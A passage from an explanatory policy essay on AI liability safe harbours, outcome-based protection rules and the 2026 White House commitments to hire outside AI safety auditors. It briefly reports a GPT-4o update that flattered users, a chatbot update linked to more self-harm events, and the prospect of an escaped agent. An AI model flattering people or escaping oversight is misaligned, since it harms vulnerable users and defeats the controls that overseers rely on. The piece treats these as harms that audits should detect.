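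A better safe harbour would use certificates that expire, perhaps after a year or whenever the developer makes a substantial update, so that protection for one version wouldn't cover a very different one. But developers might delay safety fixes if every small change required new tests, so it would make sense to let them release urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards.

Protection could also depend on outcome data. Suppose 1,000 self-harm events were expected each year without the warm chatbot's update, and the company lost its protection whenever the count reached 1,100. A harmless chatbot would lose protection by chance about once in 1,000 years, while the warm update would trigger the rule in about 93% of years. But if the true baseline were 1,100, a harmless chatbot would lose protection in about half of years. The rule would therefore need a comparison group, and someone other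 than the developer should do the counting.

Counting injuries wouldn't work for a small company. If an update raised the expected number of injuries among 100,000 users from 10 to 11.5, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance. A regulator could instead sample conversations and count dangerous replies, which are more common than injuries but only a proxy for them. For rare catastrophes, a certificate would have to be based on tests and safeguards, and expire quickly.

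### The White House auditors

On 29 September 2026, executives of leading AI companies signed safety commitments at the White House. Roll Call reports that the document lays out "layers of controls and audits" and that President Trump called it "morally binding". In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors a month before anyone decides what the auditors should check.

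Financial auditors of large US companies give one opinion on whether a company's internal controls work and another on whether its accounts are accurate. Internal controls are procedures, such as requiring a second manager to approve a release. The AI companies seem to have agreed to something much more like the first opinion. The second has no equivalent for AI yet, because there are no agreed accounts of the harm an AI system does.

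An auditor who checked only procedures could have confirmed that OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update and consulted experts, without discovering that the new model flattered people. The auditor would need OpenAI's raw data to check results by comparing people who had the update with similar people who didn't.

It is still worth checking developers' procedures, especially for dangers that leave no record of injuries. An auditor can test whether outsiders could steal a model's weights, or whether staff would respond quickly to an escaped agent. LaCasse (2026) writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Hawley criticised OpenAI for reportedly failing to take mitigation measures when it discovered the Hugging Face attack. A good audit of the company's emergency procedures might have found that weakness beforehand.

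The standards due in January could make the audits cover measured results. For example, they could require a company to release each major update to a small share of its users first, and to stop the release if dangerous replies became more common. An auditor who checked that procedure would also have to check the measurements. If the standards require only that a company has a safety team, a risk policy and regular meetings, the audits will show very little about whether its products hurt people.

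The commitments are also voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A company that publicly promised an audit and never had one might face a claim for deceiving consumers, but only if a regulator chose to bring it. Auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine choose and pay them. California has passed a law to stop unregistered firms from selling certain AI audits, but the state has until January 2029 to set up the register.
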